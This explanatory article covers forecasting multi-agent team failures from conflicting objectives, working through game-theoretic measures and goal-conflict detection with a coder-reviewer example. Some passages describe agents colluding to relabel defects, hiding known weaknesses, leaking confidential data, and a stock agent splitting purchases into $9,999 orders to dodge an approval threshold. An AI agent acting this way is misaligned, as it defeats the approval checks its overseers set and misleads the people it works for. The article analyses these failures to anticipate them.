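# Predicting How Multi-Agent Teams Fail from Conflicts Between Their Members' Objectives, and the Record of Such Predictions

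## What would it mean to predict a team's failure from its members' objectives?

Predicting a team's failure from its members' objectives means saying, before the work starts, how the team will go wrong, based on what each member is trying to achieve. A multi-agent team is a group of agents that work on a shared task. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a program that learned by trial and error, or a language model with access to tools. Teams of all these kinds sometimes fail because their members want different things. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has provided terms for describing such situations since the 1940s. Using it to forecast the failure of a particular team is a newer and more scattered effort, which draws on human disputes, experiments with learning programs and, most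 recently, teams of language-model agents.

### A coder, a reviewer and a deadline

A software company might run two language-model agents that share a release deadline. One writes code, and its score rises with the number of changes it delivers. The other reviews the code, and its score falls with every defect that reaches customers. Each agent's objective is to raise its own score. An agent's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent.

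Suppose the coder can either work carefully or rush, and the reviewer can either flag only serious defects or contest every line. The payoffs below, with the coder's first, come from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, where two arrested robbers each decide whether to confess.

| | Reviewer flags serious defects | Reviewer contests every line |
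|---|---|---|
| Coder works carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Coder rushes | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the coder is careful and the reviewer is restrained, a sound release goes out on time. If the coder rushes and the reviewer is restrained, the coder delivers more, and the defects count against the reviewer. If the coder is careful and the reviewer contests every line, the reviewer earns a nearly clean record, but the coder misses its targets. If the coder rushes and the reviewer contests every line, much of the release is still in dispute on Friday.

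The coder scores higher by rushing, whatever the reviewer does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0). The same is true for the reviewer, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The case is also a social dilemma, which *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines by two properties: each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting, whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Promising to cooperate would not help the two agents much, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

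The company could have written the scores differently. If both agents earned the same amount for a working release on Friday, they would have a common interest. If every point for the coder cost the reviewer a point, the game would be zero-sum. Everything in between is mixed-motive, which is a very large category. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face when only the ranking of outcomes matters, and notes that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is even rarer with a third player, since two of the three can usually gain by working together. Thomas Schelling made a similar point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the Nobel Prize (2018) account of his work, the book turned attention from games like chess to mixtures of common and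 conflicting interests. Nearly every real team has some conflict of objectives, so a forecaster cannot tell which teams will fail from the mere presence of conflict.

The degree of conflict might. Researchers have several ways of putting a number on it, and a simple one appears in the payoff formula that Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give for mixed-motive teams:

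payoff = α × own score + (1 − α) × team score

Here α runs from 0 (the agent cares only about the team) to 1 (only about itself), and the team score is the average of the two numbers in each cell of the table. Against a restrained reviewer, careful work gives the coder 3 and rushing gives it 2 + 2α, so rushing is better for the coder only if α is above one half. Below one half, careful work with restrained review becomes an equilibrium. But rushed work with a reviewer that contests everything remains an equilibrium, because against that reviewer rushing gives the coder 2 and careful work gives it only 2 − 2α. The company has made the good outcome possible, but the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two will occur.

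The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that most games that are not zero-sum have more than one Nash equilibrium, and it treats equilibria as tools for analysis, not as predictions of what anyone will observe. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), however, calls a Nash equilibrium "a complete prediction". The two views can be reconciled, because an equilibrium is complete in the sense that it assigns a choice to every agent, but we have to observe real agents to learn whether they make those choices. If a game has two equilibria, it has two complete predictions, and at most one of them can be correct.

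### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most widely used classification of team failures by objective. It classifies failures by whether the people responsible for the system want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

- **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash, and who each follow a different rule about which side to keep to, miscoordinate.
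- **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Formally, it is any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could be improved for some agent without making another worse off. The 2, 2 cell in the table qualifies, since 3, 3 is better for both.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that the people responsible do not want, such as pricing programs that keep prices high at the expense of customers.

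Hammond and colleagues leave out zero-sum situations in which cooperation is the goal, because one agent can gain there only if another loses. They separately treat failures that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, where objectives are not the critical feature.

They use "conflict" to mean a bad outcome. A conflict of objectives is a situation that exists before anyone has acted, in which an outcome that is better for one agent is worse for another. Anyone who confuses the two meanings will be predicting conflict from conflict, which is true by definition.

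When members' objectives conflict, we should mainly expect failures of the second type. In the software company these would be deadlock over the release, a coder that hides known weaknesses, or a reviewer that raises trivial objections to protect its record. Miscoordination is also possible, because mixed-motive agents often have several acceptable outcomes and may aim at different ones. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but neither wants the crash that follows if both go straight. To collude, the coder and the reviewer would also need a shared interest that leaves out a third party. For instance, they could relabel defects as "planned improvements" so that the coder delivers more and the reviewer's record stays clean. The tension between their scores is partly a safeguard, which is probably why the company set up a separate reviewer.

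How long a forecast stays accurate also depends on the type of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing an objective that works against the desired outcome.

Three broad types are still too coarse for someone running a team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical retail company where one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent raises its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order "critical", the cash agent demands executive approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent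 splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and has both shortages and surpluses, while each agent meets its own target. A forecaster who knew only the two objectives could plausibly have predicted the delays and the inflated priorities. The $9,999 orders depend on an approval threshold that isn't part of either objective, so predicting them would also require knowing the rules and tools available to each agent.

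### What a forecast has to contain

A complete forecast specifies the team, the task, the failure mode (the recognisable way the team goes wrong), a probability and a time. For the software company, a forecast made on Monday might read, "With these two agents under the current scoring rules, there is a 60% chance that at least a fifth of the changes for this release will still be in review at 17:00 on Friday."

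A prediction has to specify the team down to its instructions and tools because, as Reid and colleagues point out, changing a prompt or adding a tool in effect produces a different agent. They also distinguish a failure mode, which is what could happen, from a risk, which also includes its probability and the severity of its consequences. Many published lists of what can go wrong in agent teams give only failure modes. These lists are useful for deciding what to watch, but not for predicting which team will fail.

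A predicted failure needs a definition that does not depend on who is judging, and this is harder to set when the agents serve different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that hold private information for separate principals (the people or organisations they represent) and checks their runs at several levels, including the recorded events, the finished product and the agents' conduct. A team can deliver a correct product while one agent leaks confidential data. A forecast of "failure" for such a run could be scored as right or wrong, whichever suited the forecaster, unless it specified which level counts.

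The same objection applies with more force to the claim that some conflict will cause some trouble. Two agents working for a week will have at least one delay, rejected change or testy message, so no week could show the claim to be false. The forecast about Friday at 17:00 can turn out to be false, although one release will not settle whether 60% was the right number. Over fifty releases with 60% forecasts, about thirty should end in the stated way if the forecasts are well calibrated.

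Retrodiction, or explaining an outcome that is already known, is far easier than prediction. By Saturday anyone can attribute the late release to the opposed scores, and if it had gone out on time, the same person could have credited the shared deadline. Dawes explains why people often cooperate in social dilemmas by distinguishing payoffs from what people actually care about, which includes other people's welfare, social norms and conscience. He adds that, by definition, whatever a person chooses must have had the greater value to that person. This reasoning is sound, but it means that objectives inferred from a finished run will fit that run however it ended. A forecast therefore requires objectives that were recorded before the run began.

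An experiment may show that teams with conflicting objectives fail more often than similar teams without such conflicts. That result gives a forecaster good reason to expect trouble, but the forecaster makes a forecast only by using it to state the probability that a particular team will fail, before that team's outcome is known.

Failure attribution, which starts from a run that has already failed and looks for the agent or step responsible, is a separate activity from prediction. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a separate topic alongside collaboration among language-model agents. Attribution can suggest warning signs to look for, but a collection of failed runs contains no successes, so it cannot show how often the same signs appear in teams that do well. Attribution is also difficult. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026)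 notes that when researchers evaluate a team only as a whole, they can rarely trace its failure to a single model, and that agents which do well alone can do worse together.

### The base rate and the two errors

Even a precise forecast may be useless if it adds nothing to the known base rate, which is how often failure happens overall. If 90% of releases are late, someone who predicts "late" every time will be right 90% of the time without looking at any of the teams.

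Suppose the company has records of 100 releases, 30 of which failed, and had noted in advance which teams had conflicting scores. These figures are invented.

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting objectives (40 teams) | 24 | 16 |
| Compatible objectives (60 teams) | 6 | 54 |

A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every team a 30% chance of failure. One who also knows the members' objectives can give 60% for the first row and 10% for the second. A common measure of such forecasts is the AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with ties counting half. The base-rate forecaster gets 0.5, which is chance level, and the forecaster who uses objectives gets about 0.79.

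Some failures may be predictable on Monday from the difficulty of the task alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a predictor that used only fixed properties of the task, before any agent had started, and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. This is within the range of systems that watch the agents as they work. The figure concerns coding tasks and does not measure the effect of conflicts between team members, so it does not transfer directly to the software company. Still, a prediction based on conflicting objectives has to account for task difficulty. If the company gives its hardest releases to the teams with conflicting scores, the difficulty of those releases could explain most of the conflict's apparent predictive power. A fair comparison would be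 between teams that face the same task with different objectives.

The invented records also contain the two errors that matter most. One is predicting failure because the objectives conflict when the team goes on to succeed, as it did in 16 cases. Real examples are easy to find. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and each agent could gain by taking too much. With the most advanced models, the resource survived in 54% of runs, so a forecaster who always predicted collapse from the dilemma alone would have been wrong slightly more often than right.

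Some apparent conflicts between agents are only differences of role. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a procedure where a main agent drafts code or a plan and other agents criticise it under fixed rules, and it reports better code and better reviews on three benchmarks. The critics oppose the draft, but all the agents are working towards the same result. An instruction to find fault is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of objectives, and a forecaster who treated it as a conflict would wrongly predict failure.

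The six failures among teams with compatible objectives are the opposite error, and a method that looks only at objectives cannot catch them. Hammond and colleagues produced a clear case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, in simulated traffic. They trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both copies aimed to let the vehicle through. Pairs without the special training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The objectives were the same in both conditions, so a forecast based on them would have given both the same chance of failure. Recorded failures in ordinary agent teams often look similar. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists a category called "inter-agent misalignment" that covers lost information and clashing assumptions,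 neither of which requires competing goals.

The boundary between the two is not always sharp. In another case invented by Reid and colleagues, a retailer's sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders enough to meet that demand at current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and the consoles stay in the warehouse. The two agents had different objectives, but Reid and colleagues classify the case as a failure to account for what other agents will do. A forecaster who had noticed the different objectives would have been right to predict some kind of failure but wrong to predict deadlock, because neither agent tried to stop the other.

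## How is the conflict between objectives measured?

A measure of conflict turns the agents' payoffs into a number, so a forecaster can compare teams before they start work. Researchers have proposed such measures since at least the 1960s. The measures often give conflicting results for the same game because some describe how far the agents' preferences diverge, some how much each agent gains by acting selfishly, and others how much the team loses or whether its members will settle on a choice.

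It helps to apply them all to one game. The coder and the reviewer can serve again, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs (the coder's first):

| | Reviewer flags serious defects | Reviewer contests every line |
|---|---|---|
| Coder works carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Coder rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careful work and restrained review count as cooperating, while rushing and contesting every line count as defecting. The four payoffs are each written as a letter. T (temptation) is what an agent gets by defecting against a cooperator, here 5. R (reward) is what each gets if both cooperate, here 3. P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect, here 1. S (the sucker's payoff) is what a cooperator gets when the other defects, here 0. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the highest total. This game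 meets that condition because 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

To measure the conflict, a forecaster needs to know the game's payoffs as well as α, the weight an agent gives its own score relative to the team's. With the earlier payoffs, a coder with an α of 0.4 would work carefully alongside a restrained reviewer. With these payoffs, the same coder would rush, because rushing is now worth 3.5 to it and careful work only 3.

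### Payoff correlation and the cooperation index

The simplest measure is the ordinary correlation between the two agents' payoffs, with each cell of the table as one data point. Each agent's average payoff over the four cells is 2.25. Multiplying the two agents' deviations from that average in each cell and adding the results gives −10.25. Each agent's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25 / 14.75, or about −0.69. Correlation runs from −1, where the payoffs are exactly opposed, to 1, where they fully agree. By this measure the coder and the reviewer have a fairly severe conflict, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

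Correlation gives every cell the same weight, including cells that the agents will never reach. It also depends on how we list the options. If the coder had a second way to rush, with the same results as the first, the correlation would move to −0.66 even though the conflict would be the same.

A measure designed specifically for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the K-index, which Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit to Anatol Rapoport's work of 1967:

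K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The numerator is what each agent gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, and the denominator is the highest payoff minus the lowest. Here K is 2/5, or 0.4. K always lies between 0 and 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a higher K predicts more cooperation.

Games with the same K can differ in ways that matter. If R rises to 4 and P to 2, while T and S stay at 5 and 0, K is still 0.4 and the correlation is still −0.69. But an agent now gains only 1 instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and loses 2 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector. An agent that defects mainly out of greed should be easier to work with in the second game, and one that defects mainly out of fear should be harder. Gächter and colleagues note that several experiments have found different rates of cooperation in games with the same K.

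They prefer to measure three incentives separately: temptation, (T − R)/T; risk, (P − S)/P; and efficiency, (R − P)/R. These are 0.4, 1 and 0.67 in the original game, and 0.2, 1 and 0.5 in the second. Risk is 1 in both games, even though the amount at risk doubles, because (P − S)/P is always 1 when S is zero. Adding the same amount to every payoff, such as a participation fee, changes all three figures but not K.

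There are many more indexes of this type. In *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared the indexes' mathematical properties and found that many seemingly different ones are the same. This leaves six basic families, which they relate to prosociality, greed, fear and risk. No index they tested on human data explained more than 7.57% of the variance in cooperation.

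### Axelrod's index and a dispute about its direction

K applies only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Robert Axelrod's 1970 index of conflict of interest applies to bargaining more generally. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) describes this index as the share of the agents' possible joint demands that no outcome can satisfy.

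To compute the index, we need the payoffs the agents get if they fail to agree. Hausken takes these to be what each agent can secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 for both the coder and the reviewer. The most either can get is 5. The pairs of demands between these limits form a square with sides of 4 and an area of 16. Mutual cooperation satisfies any pair in which neither agent demands more than 3, an area of 4. No outcome satisfies the pairs in the remaining area of 12, so the index is 12/16, or 0.75. If the agents can also agree to choose between outcomes by lottery, they can satisfy more pairs of demands, and the index falls to 0.58.

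Axelrod predicted that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes "conflictful" behaviour more likely. Hausken objects that Axelrod defined such behaviour only for particular cases, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Forecasters therefore have no general definition of the failure they are trying to predict.

Hausken's second objection is that Axelrod's index counts payoffs that are irrelevant because the party hoping for them has no power to make the other go along. Suppose two firms must settle on a technical standard. The first firm's standard gives the two firms payoffs of 4 and 3 respectively, the second firm's gives them 3 and 4, and if both hold out they get 1 and 2. Axelrod's index is then 1/6. Now add an option that could give the first firm 6 or the second firm 5, but only if the other firm accepted its no-agreement payoff. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, and the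 firms could not have both, yet the index rises to 2/3.

The third objection is that Axelrod's index falls when failure to agree becomes worse for both sides, when it should rise. If the two firms without the extra option each get 0 when they fail to agree, the index drops from 1/6 to 1/16, because a firm that loses more by holding out has more reason to give in. Hausken argues that larger losses can instead make each firm more stubborn. If the second firm would lose a lot by holding out, the first can expect it to give in, and so insists more fiercely on its own standard. The second firm can reason in the same way about the first. Hausken therefore wants a measure that rises with the product of four payoff differences, which goes from 2 to 9 in this example.

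Both arguments are plausible, but they lead to opposite forecasts from the same payoffs. Only data on how often real agents hold out could show which is right for a given type of team.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much worse the agents do as a group when each pursues its own objective, which may matter more to a forecaster than how opposed the objectives are. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) defines it for losses, as the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the smallest total loss the agents could achieve together. For payoffs, we divide the best achievable total by the total in the worst equilibrium. The best total for the coder and the reviewer is 6, and their only equilibrium gives a total of 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. In the second game, with R at 4 and P at 2, it is 8/4, or 2. The price of anarchy therefore differs between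 the two games, although K and the correlation are the same in both.

This ratio depends on which payoff we count as zero. Adding 10 to every payoff changes no agent's incentives, but it lowers the ratio from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. If we instead count each payoff as a shortfall from 6, the losses total 10 at the equilibrium and 6 at best, a ratio of about 1.7. The difference between the two totals is 4 in all three versions. Gemp and colleagues use a difference instead of a ratio when losses can be negative.

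The exact price of anarchy is intractable to compute in general because it requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. In one method, learning agents instead estimate an upper bound for the small region of choices they are currently exploring. Each agent then adjusts how much weight it gives to the others' losses in order to lower that bound.

The price of anarchy forecasts the damage if the agents reach their worst equilibrium, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to reach it.

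### Splitting a game into parts

Another approach separates the part of a game in which the agents' interests coincide from the part in which they compete. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-player game can be split in exactly one way into the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. For each outcome, both agents receive the average of their two original payoffs in the common-interest game. In the zero-sum game, each receives half the difference between its own original payoff and the other's.

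| | Shared game (each agent) | Competitive game (coder, reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work, restrained review | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Careful work, every line contested | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Rushed work, restrained review | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Rushed work, every line contested | 1 | 0, 0 |

The shared game is worth 3, its highest entry, to each agent. In the competitive game, the coder does best by rushing and the reviewer by contesting everything, so that game is worth 0 to each. The sum is 3 each, which is what Kalai and Kalai think the agents should get if they can make binding agreements and pay each other.

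The 0 means that neither agent has an advantage over the other, which is true of every symmetric game, so it doesn't rule out competition. The entries of 2.5 and −2.5 are a better sign of competition, and they explain the negative correlation. The squared deviations from the average add up to 2.25 in the shared game and 12.5 in the competitive one. When both agents' payoffs vary equally, the correlation is the first sum minus the second, divided by their total, which again gives −10.25 / 14.75.

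Kalai and Kalai's own example is less symmetric. Two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport. The competitive game is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second, and the shared game is worth $340 to each. Adding these values gives suggested incomes of $440 and $240. To reach them, the first vendor would take the beach and pay the second $160 to go to the airport. If the vendors cannot make such a deal, the suggested incomes do not predict what they will earn.

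*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) divides a game into three parts according to how each agent's payoff changes when only that agent changes its choice.

- The **nonstrategic** part is the portion of an agent's payoff that depends only on what the others do.
- The **potential** part contains incentives that fit a single common function. Whenever one agent switches, its gain or loss in this part equals the change in that function.
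- The **harmonic** part contains incentives that lead the agents round in circles.

The coder's nonstrategic part is its average payoff over its own two options, given what the reviewer does. This is 4 if the reviewer is restrained and 0.5 if the reviewer contests every line. To find the potential part, we set the common function to 0 at mutual cooperation. The coder gains 2 by rushing, so the function rises to 2. The reviewer then gains 1 by contesting every line, so it rises to 3. The function also reaches 3 if the reviewer defects first. Because both orders give the same value, one function accounts for all the incentives, and the harmonic part is zero. This happens in every symmetric game with two agents and two options each.

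In the worked dilemma, the two agents behave as if they shared a single objective that is highest when both defect. The damage comes from the nonstrategic part of the game. By contesting everything, the reviewer lowers the coder's average payoff by 3.5, and the reviewer's own incentives don't reflect this loss. Subtracting the nonstrategic part leaves the incentives unchanged, but mutual defection, the equilibrium, now gives each agent 0.5, while mutual cooperation gives each −1. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any game, changing only the nonstrategic part can make the pure equilibria (those without random choice) exactly the outcomes that cannot be improved for one agent without harming another.

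They describe the harmonic part as representing conflicts between the players' interests. This sense of conflict is narrow. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmonic part, and neither does its competitive game, which is zero-sum with entries of 2.5 and −2.5. In that game each agent gains 2.5 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the gains along both routes to mutual defection add up to 5. A harmonic game is more like a chase, and according to *Decomposition of games* (2019), it has an equilibrium in which every player chooses among all its options with equal probability.

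### Forecasting whether learning agents will settle

The three-part split leads to a measure with a fairly specific prediction. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, compare the size of the potential part with that of the harmonic part:

potentialness = size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part)

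The result is 1 for a game with no harmonic part and 0 for a game with no potential part. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 1.00.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million games with random payoffs for each combination of agents and options they studied. They then ran a standard learning algorithm, in which each agent gradually shifts towards options with higher payoffs, on games from across the range of potentialness. A run counted as settled if, within 2,000 steps, no agent could gain more than a negligible amount by changing its own choice. Games with a potentialness below 0.4 rarely settled, and games above 0.6 mostly did. Part of the reason is that games with higher potentialness are more likely to have a strict equilibrium, where any agent that switched alone would get a lower payoff. But even among games with a strict equilibrium, the agents reached equilibrium more often when potentialness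 was higher.

The pattern also appeared in games from economics. In an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest wins, potentialness was very low when the bidders knew one another's valuations, and learning did not settle. In first-price and second-price auctions, potentialness was much higher and learning settled.

We can compute potentialness from the payoffs alone, before any agent starts to learn. But Bichler and colleagues took the figures of 0.4 and 0.6 from their own simulations, so a forecaster would have to check them on new games. Average potentialness also falls as games get larger, so a score is harder to interpret without knowing the size of the game. Even when agents settle as forecast, they may do badly, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the algorithm reliably settles on mutual defection.

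### Three games that no single number can rank

Two more games show how much the measures can differ. In a pure coordination game, two agents each save a file to one of two folders, and both get 1 if they choose the same folder and 0 otherwise. In matching pennies, one agent wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 to it otherwise. For example, an inspector wants to check the file that another agent has altered, while that agent wants to alter the file that the inspector won't check.

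| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Pure coordination | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff correlation | −0.69 | 1 | −1 |
| Axelrod's index, with lotteries | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 2 | undefined (0/0) |
| Value of the shared game to each | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the competitive game to each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potentialness | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the coordination game, two agents who choose folders at random pick different ones half the time. A forecaster who relied on correlation would not expect this failure. The price of anarchy reflects it if we include equilibria with randomness, because random choice is one of them and gives only half the best total. If we count only equilibria without randomness, the price of anarchy is 1, which indicates no problem. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the agents have some way to agree on a folder.

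Matching pennies has no stable pair of choices. Whichever agent has just lost would have done better to choose differently, so the agents can cycle through all four cells indefinitely. Correlation, Axelrod's index and potentialness all take their most extreme values in this game. The price of anarchy is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. If we add 1 to every payoff, it becomes 1, its best possible value, because the total payoff is the same in every cell and competition cannot reduce it.

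The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same potentialness as the coordination game, but its correlation is closer to that of matching pennies. Unlike the equilibrium in matching pennies, its equilibrium is worse for both agents than another available outcome. The price of anarchy is therefore the measure to use for predicting waste, and potentialness is the one to use for predicting endless revision. Potentialness does not reflect the risk that two agents with the same objective will choose different folders because nobody told them which one to use. The price of anarchy reflects this risk only if it includes equilibria in which agents choose at random.

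### Conflict in a population

These measures need a payoff for every combination of choices, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has five options, the largest table needed to compute potentialness has about ten thousand entries for two agents and about ten million for four. For large groups, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler measure of misalignment, the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. It adapts this measure from a model of controversy among people.

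Kierans and colleagues compute the probability of a clash between two randomly drawn agents separately for each "problem area", such as the speed of a release or the privacy of customers, because two agents can agree on one and clash on another. Suppose 70% of a population wants one thing, 30% wants another, and the two are incompatible. If the same agent can be drawn twice, the probability of a clash is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. Kierans and colleagues always draw two different agents, which makes the probability higher, especially in small groups. With seven agents on one side and three on the other, it is 42/90, or about 0.47. With a hundred agents split in the same proportion, it is about 0.424, and it approaches 0.42 as the group grows.

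The score is highest when the goals are evenly spread. In a large population, this maximum approaches 1/2 for two mutually exclusive goals and 2/3 for three. When goals are only partly incompatible, each pair of goals gets a conflict value between 0 and 1, which lowers the score.

A team of five drawn from a large population with the 70/30 split has about an 83% chance of including at least two members with incompatible goals, so the score of 0.42 is not the probability that a team contains a conflict. Nor is it the probability that the team will fail. Any team of two with exclusive goals scores 1, so the coder's dispute with the reviewer gets the same score as any other dispute between two members whose goals are exclusive.

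The basic formula also assumes that each agent has at most one goal per problem area, that an agent without a goal clashes with nobody, and that every agent is equally likely to be drawn. The last assumption matters most for teams. Seven coders who want speed and three reviewers who want caution score 0.47 whether the reviewers check every change or work on a different product and never meet the coders. The formula also leaves out power, so a reviewer who can block every release counts the same as one whose comments everybody ignores.

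The measure does allow for how much agents care, by giving each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for each problem area. Kierans and colleagues multiply the conflict between two agents by the square root of the product of their weights, then average over the problem areas. If the majority in the 70/30 example has a weight of 1 and the minority has a weight of 0.25, or the other way round, the score falls from 0.42 to 0.21. The score is therefore the same for a determined minority as for a determined majority, though a forecaster would probably expect different trouble from each. If one side does not care at all, its conflict with the other counts as zero, even if it is obstructing the other.

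### Known payoffs on comparable scales

Suppose the software company scores the reviewer out of 50 instead of out of 5, which multiplies all the reviewer's payoffs by ten. If this is only a change of units, the reviewer has no more reason to contest every line than before. The correlation remains −0.69. But the highest total is now 50, in the cell where the coder works carefully and gets nothing while the reviewer contests every line, and the price of anarchy rises from 3 to about 4.5. The competitive game, which was worth 0 to both, is now worth 4.5 to the reviewer and −4.5 to the coder. Potentialness falls from 1 to about 0.83, because the gains along the two routes to mutual defection no longer add up to the same amount.

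Correlation avoids this problem only because it ignores the size of the stakes. If the reviewer really had ten times as much to lose as the coder, the correlation would still be −0.69, and a forecaster relying on it would miss a difference that could decide which of them gives way. The weights that Kierans and colleagues use have a similar problem because someone has to decide that a weight of 0.5 means the same for a person as for a program.

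All of this assumes that we know the payoffs, or at least the goals. Experimenters who pay people for their choices know how much money is at stake, but Gächter and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how that money relates to what their participants value overall. A trained program usually has a written reward. A language-model agent told to "deliver quickly without lowering quality" has no T, R, P or S until somebody assigns them, and two people reading that instruction could easily assign different values.

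## How are conflicts found in written instructions or inferred from behaviour?

Most teams don't have a payoff table, so a forecaster can look for conflicts in the agents' written instructions or try to infer their objectives from their past behaviour. Methods for analysing written goals come mainly from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do. These methods can identify the circumstances in which two goals become incompatible. Inference from behaviour is less reliable, because very different objectives can lead to the same choices.

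### Boundary conditions

Some goals are always incompatible, as when agents are told to convert one program into three different languages, while others clash only occasionally. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) formalizes these occasional clashes. Goals diverge if some feasible circumstance, called a boundary condition, makes it impossible to satisfy them all.

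The standard example is a controller for a pump in a mine, which has two goals:

- **No flooding:** whenever the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- **No explosion:** whenever methane is present, the pump is off at the next step.

The controller can meet both goals as long as high water and methane never coincide. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off at the next step. "High water and methane at the same time" is therefore a boundary condition, and it passes three formal tests:

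1. **Inconsistency.** The condition, the goals and the known facts about the mine cannot all be true together.
2. **Minimality.** If we drop any one goal, the rest become possible again. Without the explosion goal the controller can run the pump, and without the flooding goal it can leave the pump off.
3. **Non-triviality.** The condition is not just a restatement of "at least one goal fails".

The same analysis works for the software company. Suppose the coder's instructions are to release every change within a day of submitting it, and the reviewer's are to block any change that has an open objection. The boundary condition is an objection that stays open for a whole day after submission. The agents bring this about themselves, since the reviewer decides what to object to and the coder decides what to fix, whereas in the mine water and gas bring about the boundary condition. So a forecaster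 who has found the company's boundary condition still has to predict how the agents will behave.

Engineers can also use a boundary condition to repair the conflict. They usually narrow the flooding goal so that the pump runs when the water is high and there is no methane. The goals no longer diverge, although the mine may now flood. An exception clause in an instruction can therefore remove a conflict that a forecaster would see if they read only a summary.

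### Automatic search and what it finds

The 1998 method could find boundary conditions only for goals that matched a few fixed patterns. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) removed most of this restriction. The paper's program builds a graph of all the ways to satisfy the goals, then looks for conditions that fall outside it. Building the graph takes a great deal of computation for larger sets of goals.

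In *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) search by trial and error instead. Their program starts with fragments of the goals, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the candidates that come closest to passing the three tests. They ran it ten times on each of 16 specifications, including a lift, a cash machine and the London Ambulance Service. It found a boundary condition for every specification, but only 115 of the 160 runs succeeded. For the ambulance service, three of the ten runs did. The slowest run overall took more than nine hours. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021) repeated the search in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, and for six of the 16 specifications no run found a boundary condition.

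A logic checker confirms every condition that the search reports, so each one meets the definition. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the goals are compatible.

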